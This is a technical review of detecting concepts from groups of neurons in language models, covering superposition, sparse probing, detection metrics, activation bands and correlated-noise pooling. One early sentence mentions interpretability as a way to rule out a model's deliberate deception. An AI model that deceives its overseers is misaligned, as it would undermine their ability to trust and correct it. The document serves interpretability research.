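# Detecting concepts in language models from groups of neurons

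## Neurons, populations and what it means to detect a concept

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them in stages, and predicts the next piece of text. Concept detection is the attempt to tell from the intermediate numbers whether the text being processed has some property, such as containing the word "cheese", being in French, or making a false statement. To build a detector, a researcher collects examples labelled as having or lacking the property, which in practice define the concept, then records the model's activity on them and looks for a rule that separates the two groups.

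Such a rule can use one number or many. Early work mostly studied what individual units respond to, partly influenced by reports of "Jennifer Aniston neurons" in the human brain. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) instead recognises a concept by the joint activity of a large group of units, a method called population averaging. Interest in such methods comes partly from safety concerns. Bau's course notes, *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2024), describe the hope of one group at the AI company Anthropic that a full list of the properties a model represents would help people rule out behaviours such as deliberate deception.

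### Inside a transformer

LLaMA-3-8B, which Meta released in 2024, is a small, much-studied transformer, the design behind most current language models. It first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model may split "running" into "run" and "ning". According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a token covers 3.94 characters of English on average. The model then looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector, or list, of 4,096 numbers.

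From there each token's vector passes through 32 layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "game" is different after a paragraph about football than after one about poaching. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. In LLaMA-3-8B it contains 14,336 units. Each unit computes a single number from the whole incoming vector, using a nonlinear step, then multiplies its own fixed pattern of 4,096 numbers by that number and adds the result to the vector. These units are the MLP neurons, and the model has 458,752 of them.

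Both parts add to the vector rather than overwrite it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, a final step called the unembedding converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token. A single MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates (3.5 times in LLaMA-3-8B), so Elhage and colleagues expected the stream to be crowded and unusually hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues take their readings from this stream.

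An activation vector contains all the numbers from one layer at one token. A passage of 100 tokens gives 100 activation vectors at each of the 32 layers, or about 13 million numbers from the residual stream alone. A detector usually processes one vector at a time.

### Which numbers count as neurons

Wu and colleagues call the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream "neurons". So does *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024), which lists LLaMA-3-8B as having 4,096 neurons in each of 33 layers, the extra layer presumably being the embedding. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, however, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve the word for numbers that the architecture singles out, as the nonlinear step does for each MLP neuron. Nothing in the architecture singles out the residual stream's coordinates. An engineer could rotate the whole space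 and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave identically with different coordinates.

In theory, then, one coordinate of the stream should be no more meaningful than any other direction in the same space, but real models depart from this. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, started from a finding that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In their own model, which had 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 such outliers. They also measured kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are, which should equal 3 if the coordinates are arbitrary. It was far higher, but dropped to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activity. They tentatively attribute the outliers to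 the Adam optimiser, a standard algorithm for adjusting a model's weights, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate. Models they trained with a rotated stream had no outliers in the stream and performed just as well.

The choice of coordinates matters more for some detectors than others. Rotating the coordinates does not change a weighted sum over all of them, provided the weights are rotated too, and it does not change the ordinary distance between two full vectors. Population averaging keeps some coordinates and discards the rest, so its results depend on a coordinate system that the model does not require. It may still be a good detector, but this dependence weakens any claim that the chosen coordinates are natural parts of the model. The word "neuron" is now commonly used in a broad sense for any one number in a layer's activity, so the reader has to check whether that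 number comes from an MLP or from the residual stream.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons come close to representing a single concept, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts, so finding one neuron is often not enough to detect a concept. Elhage and colleagues report that single-concept neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Their proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap.

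For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three concepts, such as cheese, contracts and thunder. If the horizontal axis of a graph is the activity of neuron 1 and the vertical axis is the activity of neuron 2, every possible activation vector of the layer is a point on the graph. There are too few axes to give each concept its own, so the concepts are represented by three arrows of length 1 from the origin, 120 degrees apart. Cheese points right, to (1, 0), contracts points up and left, to (−0.5, 0.87), and thunder points down and left, to (−0.5, −0.87).

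Both neurons are polysemantic in this drawing. Neuron 1 rises for cheese and falls to −0.5 for both contracts and thunder, so a reading of −0.5 could come from either. A detector that uses both neurons can distinguish the three concepts when they appear alone. Its score is a weighted sum of the two readings, with the coordinates of a concept's arrow as the weights. The score is 1 when that concept is present alone and −0.5 when either of the others is. A concept's score drops when others are present too. With cheese and contracts both present, the point moves to (0.5, 0.87) and each of them scores only 0.5. With all three present, the arrows cancel, the point returns to the centre, and every detector gives zero.

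Three arrows at 120 degrees cause only missed detections, but five equally spaced arrows can also cause false alarms. Neighbouring arrows are then 72 degrees apart, so each concept that is present adds about 0.31 to the scores of its neighbours. If an absent concept lies between two that are present, it scores about 0.62, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag it.

Elhage and colleagues studied why training would produce such an arrangement, using very small networks and artificial data. They generated lists of features, each of which was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, and trained a network to compress each list into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the most important ones, one per dimension, and dropped the others. When the features were mostly zero, it packed in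 extra ones at overlapping angles. This worked because overlapping features were rarely active together, and a nonlinear step at the output removed much of the small interference that remained. Three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions form the triangle just described.

It is less certain how far this carries over to a model like LLaMA-3-8B, and the paper itself describes the generalisation to real networks as very unclear. Superposition is one explanation for the polysemantic neurons that have been observed. A layer could also store just two concepts in two neurons, with both arrows turned 45 degrees away from the axes. Each neuron would then respond to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. A rotation would recover one clean axis per concept in this case, which is impossible under superposition because there are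 more concepts than axes.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for cases where concepts outnumber neurons. It is a separate network that researchers train on a model's activation vectors. Its first half converts each vector into the activities of a dictionary of units, or latents, usually many more than the vector has numbers. Its second half rebuilds the vector as a sum of fixed patterns, one per latent, each scaled by that latent's activity. Training rewards accurate rebuilding while forcing nearly all latents to be zero for any given token, either through a penalty or by keeping only the few largest activities. Researchers hope that each latent will represent one concept, as the neurons do not. To use an SAE as a detector, a researcher finds a latent that is active on the concept and sets a threshold on its activity. Even a single latent's activity depends on many neurons, because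 it is computed from a weighted sum over the whole activation vector. Comparing SAE latents with neuron groups therefore means comparing two ways of choosing weights and drawing boundaries.

### Where the population view comes from

Neuroscientists met the same problem decades earlier, with arm movements. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, trained monkeys to reach from a central button to one of eight others placed around it in three dimensions, and recorded 282 cells in the motor cortex. For 224 of them a simple formula described the firing rate:

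rate = b + k cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, b is a baseline and k is the strength of the tuning. For one cell in the paper, b and k were both about 17 impulses per second. That cell fired at about 35 impulses per second when the monkey reached in its preferred direction, almost none when it reached in the opposite direction, and 17 when it reached at any right angle to the preferred direction. A rate of 17 therefore fits a whole circle of directions, and measuring that one cell more precisely would not narrow them down.

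The population does narrow down the direction of movement. For each cell, Georgopoulos and colleagues drew an arrow along the preferred direction, with a length equal to the firing rate minus the baseline (a negative length reverses the arrow). They added up all 224 arrows and named the sum the population vector. It pointed very close to the direction of the actual movement, which generally fell within a 95 per cent confidence cone around the vector. *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets* (Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz, 1988) described the code with 475 cells. The 1986 team had to assemble its population from recordings of single cells, whereas in a language model every activation is available at every token, which is one reason the approach transfers so easily.

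Successfully decoding a signal from neurons does not show how the system works. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* (2016) uses the population vector as a decoding technique but disputes that tuning to movement variables best explains what the cells are doing. The same gap between decoding a signal and explaining it exists throughout the work on language models.

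The two sides of the wider disagreement in neuroscience are called Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian. Sherringtonian explanation, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, accounts for behaviour by specific cells and the connections between them. Hopfieldian explanation, named after the physicist John Hopfield, describes a space of possible population states and how activity moves through it, and treats the role of each cell as secondary. Interpretability research on language models includes both styles. Tracing a circuit from neuron to neuron is Sherringtonian. Representation engineering, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, is Hopfieldian. It records the activity that goes with a target such as truthfulness, fits a linear model to find the direction that predicts the target, and can then push activity along that direction to change the language model's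 behaviour.

In the most recent comparison of language models and the human brain, *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue that the two have arrived at a similar format. In both, distances and angles between patterns of activity carry meaning, and single units have mixed, context-dependent responses. Neuroscientists call the brain's counterpart of polysemantic neurons mixed selectivity. One piece of their evidence is that a linear map from a model's vectors to recordings from language areas of the cortex can predict brain activity for words that weren't used to fit the map.

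Nastase and colleagues caution that a good linear map shows that both systems encode some of the same features of the text, but does not by itself show that they share an architecture or an algorithm. Similarly, being able to decode a grammatical category from the model's activity does not mean that the category drives the computation. They also acknowledge apparent exceptions, such as the "concept cells" that seem to respond to one particular person or thing, and leave them as a problem for future research. For concept detection, the brain comparison is best taken as a reason to try population readouts. Researchers still need to measure whether these outperform single units in a given model.

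### Two things called averaging

Population methods often involve averaging, which can mean two quite different operations. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the word "cheese" occurs three times in a text.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Mean over neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "cheese" | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Second "cheese" | 2.2 | −0.8 | −1.5 | −0.03 |
| Third "cheese" | 1.8 | −1.2 | 1.0 | 0.53 |
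| Mean over occurrences | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | |

Averaging each column over the occurrences gives one mean per neuron, and together these form the vector (2.0, −1.0, 0.0). This vector is a template of the layer's typical activation at the word "cheese", and a detector can measure how far any new activation vector lies from it. As the number of occurrences grows, the effects of particular sentences tend to cancel and the template approaches the true mean. Wu and colleagues average in this way. Neurons 1 and 2 barely change between occurrences while neuron 3 varies widely, and their method also uses this difference.

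Averaging along a row, over neurons at a single token, gives one number and loses the pattern across the neurons. The vector (−1.0, 2.0, 0.5) has the same mean as the first "cheese", 0.50, but a very different pattern. In the residual stream, flipping a coordinate's sign and adjusting the weights to match changes the mean but not the model's behaviour, so there is little reason to expect the mean to track a concept. Averaging over neurons can make sense when a researcher has already picked units that all rise with the same concept. The average is then a weighted sum with equal weights, and usually a weaker detector than one whose weights come from data.

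### Scores, thresholds and errors

Whatever its design, a detector first produces a score, one number per activation vector. The score may be the activity of one neuron, a weighted sum over many, or the closeness of a vector to a template. A threshold then turns the score into a decision: the detector flags every token that scores at or above it. (For distances the rule runs the other way, and the detector flags whatever lies within a certain radius.)

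Take an invented test with 1,000 tokens, of which 50 have the concept.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Concept absent | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of tokens with the concept that the detector flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of tokens without the concept that it flags, here 19 out of 950, or 2 per cent. Wu and colleagues judge their detectors by these two rates. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that have the concept, here 40 out of 59, or 68 per cent. It is much worse than a 2 per cent false positive rate would suggest because tokens without the concept are so numerous, and it falls further as the concept gets rarer.

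Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 97.1 per cent in this example. That sounds excellent until one notices that a detector which never flags anything would reach 95 per cent. For rare concepts many researchers prefer the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With the counts above, F1 is 0.73. The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the smaller of the two, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging every token (which gives perfect recall but poor precision) or by flagging only its highest-scoring token. F1 does not count the 931 correct rejections.

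All of these figures are for a single threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate can fall. Plotting the two rates against each other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarises the score's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen token with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen token without it, with ties counting as half. For example, if two tokens with the concept score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

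A high AUROC shows that a good threshold may exist, but researchers still have to find it using data other than the test set. All of these measures can also be misleading if the examples are too easy. The 950 tokens without the concept could come from random prose, or they could include many instances of "cake" and "cheesecake". A cheese detector might have a false positive rate of 2 per cent on the first set and a far higher one on the second.

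## What a single neuron can and cannot detect

The simplest detector uses the activity of one neuron as its score. To find a neuron for "cheese", a researcher sorts each neuron's readings on labelled text into two piles, one from tokens with the concept and one from tokens without it. With thousands of neurons to search, a quick first step is to rank them by the gap between the two averages:

gap = mean activity with the concept − mean activity without it

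A large negative gap is as useful as a large positive one, because the detector can flag low readings instead of high ones. But the gap doesn't measure spread, and a neuron with a gap of 2 is nearly useless if its readings routinely vary by 10. So the researcher compares the full distributions for the best candidates and picks the cut-off that works best on the training text. Fitting a logistic regression to a single neuron is equivalent, because its yes-or-no predictions also reduce to a cut-off on that neuron's readings.

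Some concepts, such as being in French, apply to a whole passage. Researchers often average a neuron's activity over each passage before comparing passages. This makes the search easier but the result less precise, because a neuron that responds only to French nouns could be mistaken for one that responds to French in general.

### Why the strongest activations mislead

A common shortcut is to name a neuron after whatever the texts that activate it most have in common. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to cheese and more weakly to contracts, and a researcher has recorded its activity on 100,000 tokens.

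| Activity | Cheese | Contracts | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 to 8 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 to 6 | 80 | 200 | 40 |
| 2 to 4 | 30 | 170 | 2,570 |
| Below 2 | 10 | 10 | 96,790 |
| Total | 200 | 400 | 99,400 |

The 20 strongest activations are all on cheese tokens, so anyone who reads only those will call this a cheese neuron. But with a cut-off of 8, the neuron detects only those 20 of the 200 cheese tokens. A cut-off of 6 detects 80, with a precision of 80 per cent. A cut-off of 4 detects 160 but also flags 260 other tokens, which lowers precision to 38 per cent. Between 4 and 6, contract tokens outnumber cheese tokens by more than two to one. The AUROC is still about 0.97 (treating tokens in the same row as ties), because almost all the tokens without cheese are in the bottom row, where they are easy to reject.

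*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes an MLP neuron in an early layer of Pythia-70M, the smallest in the family of open models it covers. The neuron fires on the word "factors" in "prime factors", and on many unrelated phrases. On a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on a fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 would have missed nearly everything else the neuron does.

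Gurnee and colleagues found the neuron while searching for neurons that detect compound words. The search didn't reveal the neuron's other responses because every example without "prime factors" contained one of the two words in some other pair. Many neurons separated these examples from the ones with "prime factors" almost perfectly, and their other responses appeared only when the researchers tested them on a much wider range of text.

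### Sparse probing

The same study is the standard reference for a more systematic search, which uses k-sparse probes. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that gives a non-zero weight to at most k neurons. With k = 1 it is a single-neuron detector, and raising k shows how much each extra neuron adds. Gurnee and colleagues used these probes on MLP neurons to detect more than 100 properties of text, from parts of speech to programming languages, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

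The hard part is choosing the k neurons. One MLP layer of the largest model has 16,384 neurons, which gives about 134 million possible pairs and about 10^29 possible sets of eight, too many to try them all. The method that takes the least compute ranks neurons by the gap between averages and keeps the top k. It scores each neuron alone, so it may keep several that carry the same information. Another method trains a probe on many neurons with an L1 penalty, which pushes small weights towards zero, and keeps the neurons with the largest weights. A slower variant repeatedly drops the neurons with the smallest weights and retrains on the rest. Gurnee and colleagues also used a solver that can prove it has found the best set, but they limited it to 50 candidate neurons and one minute, and it often ran out of time. After choosing neurons by any of these methods, they fitted a new probe to them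 and tested it on held-out text.

The table gives the average F1 over all models and properties, using the best layer for each.

| How the neurons were chosen | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Largest gap between averages | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Largest weights in an L1 probe | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Solver | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

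Going from one well-chosen neuron to eight raises F1 by only 0.06 to 0.09. The crude gap ranking does as well as any other method with one neuron but slightly worse with eight, as expected, since it ignores overlap between neurons. Perhaps the most surprising result is in the random row, where one neuron gets an F1 of 0.57 (helped by taking the best layer). In many of these datasets one example in five had the property, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.33. Information about these properties must therefore be spread widely across the layer.

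The averages cover very different cases. The best single neurons track the kind of document in the input. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model is active on the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages, and others track French text or US patent documents. These neurons also affect the model's predictions. Setting one French neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised its prediction error on French text by 8 per cent and barely affected other text. In the largest model, the same operation raised the error by only 0.2 per cent. Even these neurons have exceptions. Many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments, and the French neuron is active on French names in English text.

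Gurnee and colleagues looked for a single neuron that detects false statements and did not find one. Their probe improved as they added neurons, up to about 1,024, where it reached 90 per cent accuracy. They suspect that even this probe was detecting endings to which the model gave low probability, rather than falsehood.

For scores in between, the errors often suggest what a neuron tracks. High recall with low precision suggests something broader than the label. One neuron fired on every passive verb in the test, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. High precision with low recall suggests something narrower, as with the neuron that fired on most verbs but not on passives. A neuron can have the same problem despite a good score if the confusing cases are rare. A neuron for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than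 half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among randomly sampled tokens to affect the score.

Accuracy can rise with k for at least two reasons. The neurons may be polysemantic and share only the concept in question. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security" and to many other things. Each is a poor detector alone because some unrelated phrases activate it more strongly, but the sum of the three separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed. Alternatively, the label may combine several narrower concepts. If the model has one neuron for each sport, a detector for athletes needs several neurons, even if each neuron responds only to its own sport. Plotting F1 against k cannot distinguish these cases. Checking whether the neurons fire on the same examples helps, because neurons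 for different sports would mostly fire on different ones.

### How few neurons are enough

Two studies from 2026 show how small a useful set can be and why its size is easy to misread. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026) tried to distinguish AI-written text from human writing using BERT, an older language model, without training it further. BERT puts a marker at the start of each text, and researchers often treat the vector at that marker as a summary of the text. The study joined these vectors from all 12 layers, which gave 9,216 numbers per text. These numbers are residual-stream coordinates, not MLP neurons.

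For each of six AI text generators, Blicharz and Grunwald took 7,500 texts, half of them by humans, and trained an L1 probe 15 times on different portions of the data. They called a neuron stable if it received a non-zero weight in at least 12 of the 15 runs. Depending on the generator, between 45 and 62 neurons passed, well under 1 per cent of the total. A probe that used only these was right on 86.5 to 97.2 per cent of texts, compared with 90.5 to 98.8 per cent for a probe on the full vector. (Guessing would give 50 per cent.)

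The stable neurons are enough for a decent detector, but the full-vector probe does not need them. When the researchers replaced the selected neurons with their average values, that probe lost at most 0.11 percentage points of accuracy for five generators and 1.06 points for the sixth, because thousands of other coordinates carried much the same information. The chosen sets also depend on which model generated the text. GPT-2 had 60 stable neurons and MPT, another model, had 52, but only 12 were in both sets, and three pairs of generators had none in common. In a harder test, Blicharz and Grunwald chose the neurons using some families of generators and tested the probe on a family left out of training. With 91 to 125 neurons, accuracy was 76.3 to 93.7 per cent, against 88.6 to 99.7 per cent for the full vector. Using a small set therefore loses more accuracy when the test text differs from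 the training text.

*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin et al., 2026) describes an even smaller detector. It detects three mistakes by models that can call tools such as a search engine: failing to call a tool when one is needed, calling one when none applies, and calling the right tool with wrong arguments. For the first two, it reads the model's MLP neurons at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. For wrong arguments, it reads the finished call. An L1 search over the neurons reduced the detector to one or two neurons for missed calls, 2 to 16 for unnecessary calls and about 128 for wrong arguments.

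The accuracy figures in the same study mostly come from larger sets of neurons. In three models from different families, detectors that could choose from 34 to 55 neurons had AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 for unnecessary calls, 0.81 to 1.00 for missed calls and 0.77 to 0.81 for wrong arguments. When detectors could choose from thousands of neurons, the AUROC for wrong arguments rose to between 0.86 and 0.90 across six models. Apparently, the decision whether to call a tool is easy to detect from a few neurons, while information about whether a call is correct is spread across more of them.

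The near-perfect scores warrant caution for two reasons. Ke and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and, for missed and unnecessary calls, kept only the prompts on which all eight agreed. This removed the borderline cases, which a deployed detector would have to handle. Also, random sets of neurons, of the same size and spread over the same layers, detected the mistakes almost as well as the selected neurons. Random neurons did clearly worse in the Pythia experiments, but those sets had at most eight neurons. Careful selection seems to matter most when a detector uses only a handful of neurons, and much less when it uses a few dozen.

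Finding the neurons that predict a mistake also did not identify the ones that cause it. When Ke and colleagues altered the activity of the neurons with the largest probe weights, the model's use of tools changed no more than it did under control interventions. They could change it by pushing along directions built from a much larger set of neurons, chosen for how much each adds to the residual stream. A later section discusses whether a second search would pick the same neurons.

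### Bands instead of thresholds

A cut-off assumes that the concept sits at one end of a neuron's range. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, argue that a polysemantic neuron often has a separate band of activity for each concept, so that a detector should check whether a reading falls inside the right band. Their method is called NeuronLens. It collects one neuron's readings on all the examples of a concept, computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, and assigns the concept this range:

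[μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

The constant τ sets the width. Haider and colleagues use 2.5, which covers about 98.8 per cent of a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The approach relies on the readings for each concept being roughly normal. In their tests on five datasets of labelled text, at least 91 per cent of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B stayed within a 10 per cent tolerance of the normal curve. "Neuron" here again means a coordinate of the residual stream, in this case near the end of the model.

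Bands are most useful for a concept whose readings fall between those of other concepts. Suppose a neuron's average reading is 0 for sport, 5 for business and 10 for science, each with a standard deviation of 1. No single cut-off can isolate business, but the band from 2.5 to 7.5 captures 98.8 per cent of business readings and only 0.6 per cent of the readings for each of the other two. Bands work much less well when the averages are closer together. If they are 0, 3 and 6, a business band of the same width, from 0.5 to 5.5, still captures 98.8 per cent of business readings, but it also captures 31 per cent of the readings for sport and 31 per cent of those for science.

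In real models, the activation bands for different concepts often overlap. Haider and colleagues measured this overlap for pairs of concepts. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to sort articles into 14 categories, 86 per cent of pairs overlapped by less than a quarter. In Llama-3.2-3B, which had no such fine-tuning, only 4 per cent of pairs were that distinct on a dataset of emotions, and 42 per cent overlapped by more than three quarters. For some neurons, the activation curves for different concepts are almost identical, so no choice of range will separate them. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that bands reduce the mixing of concepts without removing it. Their datasets also assign every text to one of a few classes, whereas most tokens in ordinary text belong to none of them. A band near a neuron's usual activation would flag many of those tokens.

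The main evidence for NeuronLens comes from erasing concepts, which is a different task from detecting them. For each concept, Haider and colleagues took the 30 or 50 per cent of neurons with the largest average activity. They set those neurons to zero either on every text or only when a reading fell within the concept's band. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model then lost on the target concept and on the others.

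| Model and dataset | Target, whole neuron | Target, band only | Others, whole neuron | Others, band only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87 | 85 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 74 | 74 | 10 | 4 |
| GPT-2, article categories | 81 | 78 | 15 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news topics | 93 | 94 | 66 | 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, emotions | 80 | 80 | 70 | 59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, article categories | 99 | 99 | 91 | 66 |

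Erasing bands removed the target about as thoroughly as erasing whole neurons and did less damage elsewhere, by up to 25 points. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 7.0 to about 8 with bands and to about 12 or 13 with whole neurons. Any rule that leaves part of the activity alone would have some of this advantage. The remaining damage in Llama was also large, since the other categories of article still lost 66 points when one was erased with bands. If the bands had been cleanly separate, the other concepts should have lost very little.

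The study ranked neurons by average activation size, which probably made the overlap worse. This method favours coordinates that are large whatever the text is about, like the outliers in the residual stream described earlier. A detector needs coordinates that differ between concepts, so it would be better to rank them by that difference.

### Sparse circuits of neurons

Single neurons look like a poor unit of analysis on the evidence so far, so many researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that these researchers gave up on neurons too early, partly because earlier comparisons had measured the wrong quantities.

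Their subject is circuits, meaning small sets of components that together produce a particular behaviour. The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the size of that preference is the difference between the scores it gives the two words. To test a candidate circuit, Arora and colleagues fixed everything outside it at its average activity and measured how much of the preference survived:

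faithfulness = (preference with the circuit only − preference with nothing) / (preference of the full model − preference with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every component is fixed at its average. If the preference for "are" is 5 points in the full model, 4.5 in the circuit alone, and 0 with nothing, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also checked that the preference disappears when only the circuit is fixed at its average.

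Earlier work compared SAE latents with the output of each MLP, which has 4,096 coordinates. The down-projection matrix produces this output by adding up the neurons' fixed patterns, so each coordinate mixes contributions from all the neurons and is no more a natural unit than a coordinate of the residual stream. The MLP neurons are the values just before the down-projection, and the nonlinear step makes training more likely to align concepts with them. Arora and colleagues measured these neurons and found circuits about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs.

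A gap between neurons and SAEs remained until the researchers also changed how they ranked the neurons. The usual method estimates a neuron's effect by moving its activity in small steps between its values on two versions of a sentence. RelP instead treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons almost fully reproduced the model's behaviour on agreement, which is roughly the number of SAE latents required. This is good evidence that individual neurons are meaningful parts of the computation. Using neurons also avoids having to train an SAE and the errors an SAE makes when it reconstructs the activity.

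Some of those neurons have strong effects by themselves. Changing the activity of one neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?"

A neuron can be part of a circuit without being a good detector. The ranking multiplies how much a neuron's activity changes between the singular and plural versions of a sentence by how strongly that change affects the choice of verb. It does not penalize a neuron for firing on other text. Because the test sentences contain no dates, a neuron that responds to both plural subjects and dates would rank just as high as one that responds only to plural subjects. It would be a poor detector of plurals in a newspaper, where it would also fire on dates.

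The circuit for the Dallas question contains examples of this. Arora and colleagues sorted 23 of its neurons into groups by meaning, using automatically generated descriptions. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. A neuron that helps the model output "Austin" responds to words ending in "un". Each neuron can contribute to the right answer here because the other active neurons narrow it down, but a detector that reads only one neuron lacks the information from the others.

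A neuron can also detect a concept well but have little effect on the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that tracked people's gender and occupation well, but removing them one at a time hardly affected the model's ability to answer questions about those facts. A circuit search could reasonably leave such neurons out, although they would be better detectors than many of the neurons it keeps.

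## Why combining neurons helps, and when it does not

A neuron whose activity rises only slightly for a concept is a poor detector on its own, but a hundred such neurons together can make an excellent one. How much combining them helps depends on how often their errors coincide and how the detector weights each neuron.

### The pooling formula

Suppose each of k neurons is more active by δ on average when the concept is present, and its readings have standard deviation σ among tokens with the same label. The simplest population readout scores a token by averaging the k readings. This score also rises by δ on average when the concept is present, so averaging helps only if it reduces the spread.

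If the neurons vary independently, high readings in some tend to offset low readings in others, and the standard deviation of the average falls to σ/√k. Usually they share some of their variation. The noise correlation ρ between two neurons is the correlation of their readings across tokens with the same label. (Mixing the labels would add correlation that exists only because both neurons respond to the concept.) If every pair has the same ρ, the variance of the sum contains k terms of σ² and k(k − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the result that Abbott and Dayan (1999), in *The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code*, take as their starting point:

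variance of the average = (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The separation between the two classes is the shift in the score divided by the score's standard deviation:

separation = (δ/σ) × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

We can convert a separation into a true positive rate by assuming that the scores are normally distributed. A threshold with a 1 per cent false positive rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average score of tokens without the concept. The true positive rate is the share of a standard normal distribution below (separation − 2.33). The table uses weak neurons, with δ/σ = 0.5.

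| Neurons averaged | Separation, independent | True positive rate | Separation, ρ = 0.1 | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3% | 0.5 | 3% |
| 10 | 1.58 | 23% | 1.15 | 12% |
| 100 | 5.0 | over 99% | 1.51 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | over 99% | 1.57 | 23% |

A correlation of 0.1 is barely visible on a scatter plot of two neurons, but it is enough to make a pool of 100 neurons miss four cases in five instead of detecting almost all of them. Adding more neurons hardly helps, because the separation can never exceed (δ/σ)/√ρ, which is 1.58 here, the same separation that ten independent neurons achieve.

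In *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, the neuroscientists Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome asked why trained observers are often no more sensitive to small changes than one of their neurons, when pooling many neurons should make them far more sensitive. One possible answer is that the noise in different neurons is correlated. Abbott and Dayan cite correlation estimates of 0.1 to 0.2 for a visual area in monkeys. Other researchers had concluded from these estimates that accuracy would stop improving beyond about 100 neurons. That conclusion holds for a plain average, but a readout that weights the neurons better can sometimes keep improving beyond that limit.

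### What counts as noise in a language model

*The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke, 2021) defines noise as whatever varies when the stimulus stays the same, including interference from unrelated activity. For a concept detector, the equivalent is everything that varies among tokens with the same label, such as whether "cheese" occurs in a recipe, a joke or a customs form. Activations can be noisy in this sense even though a transformer produces the same activation vector every time it processes the same text.

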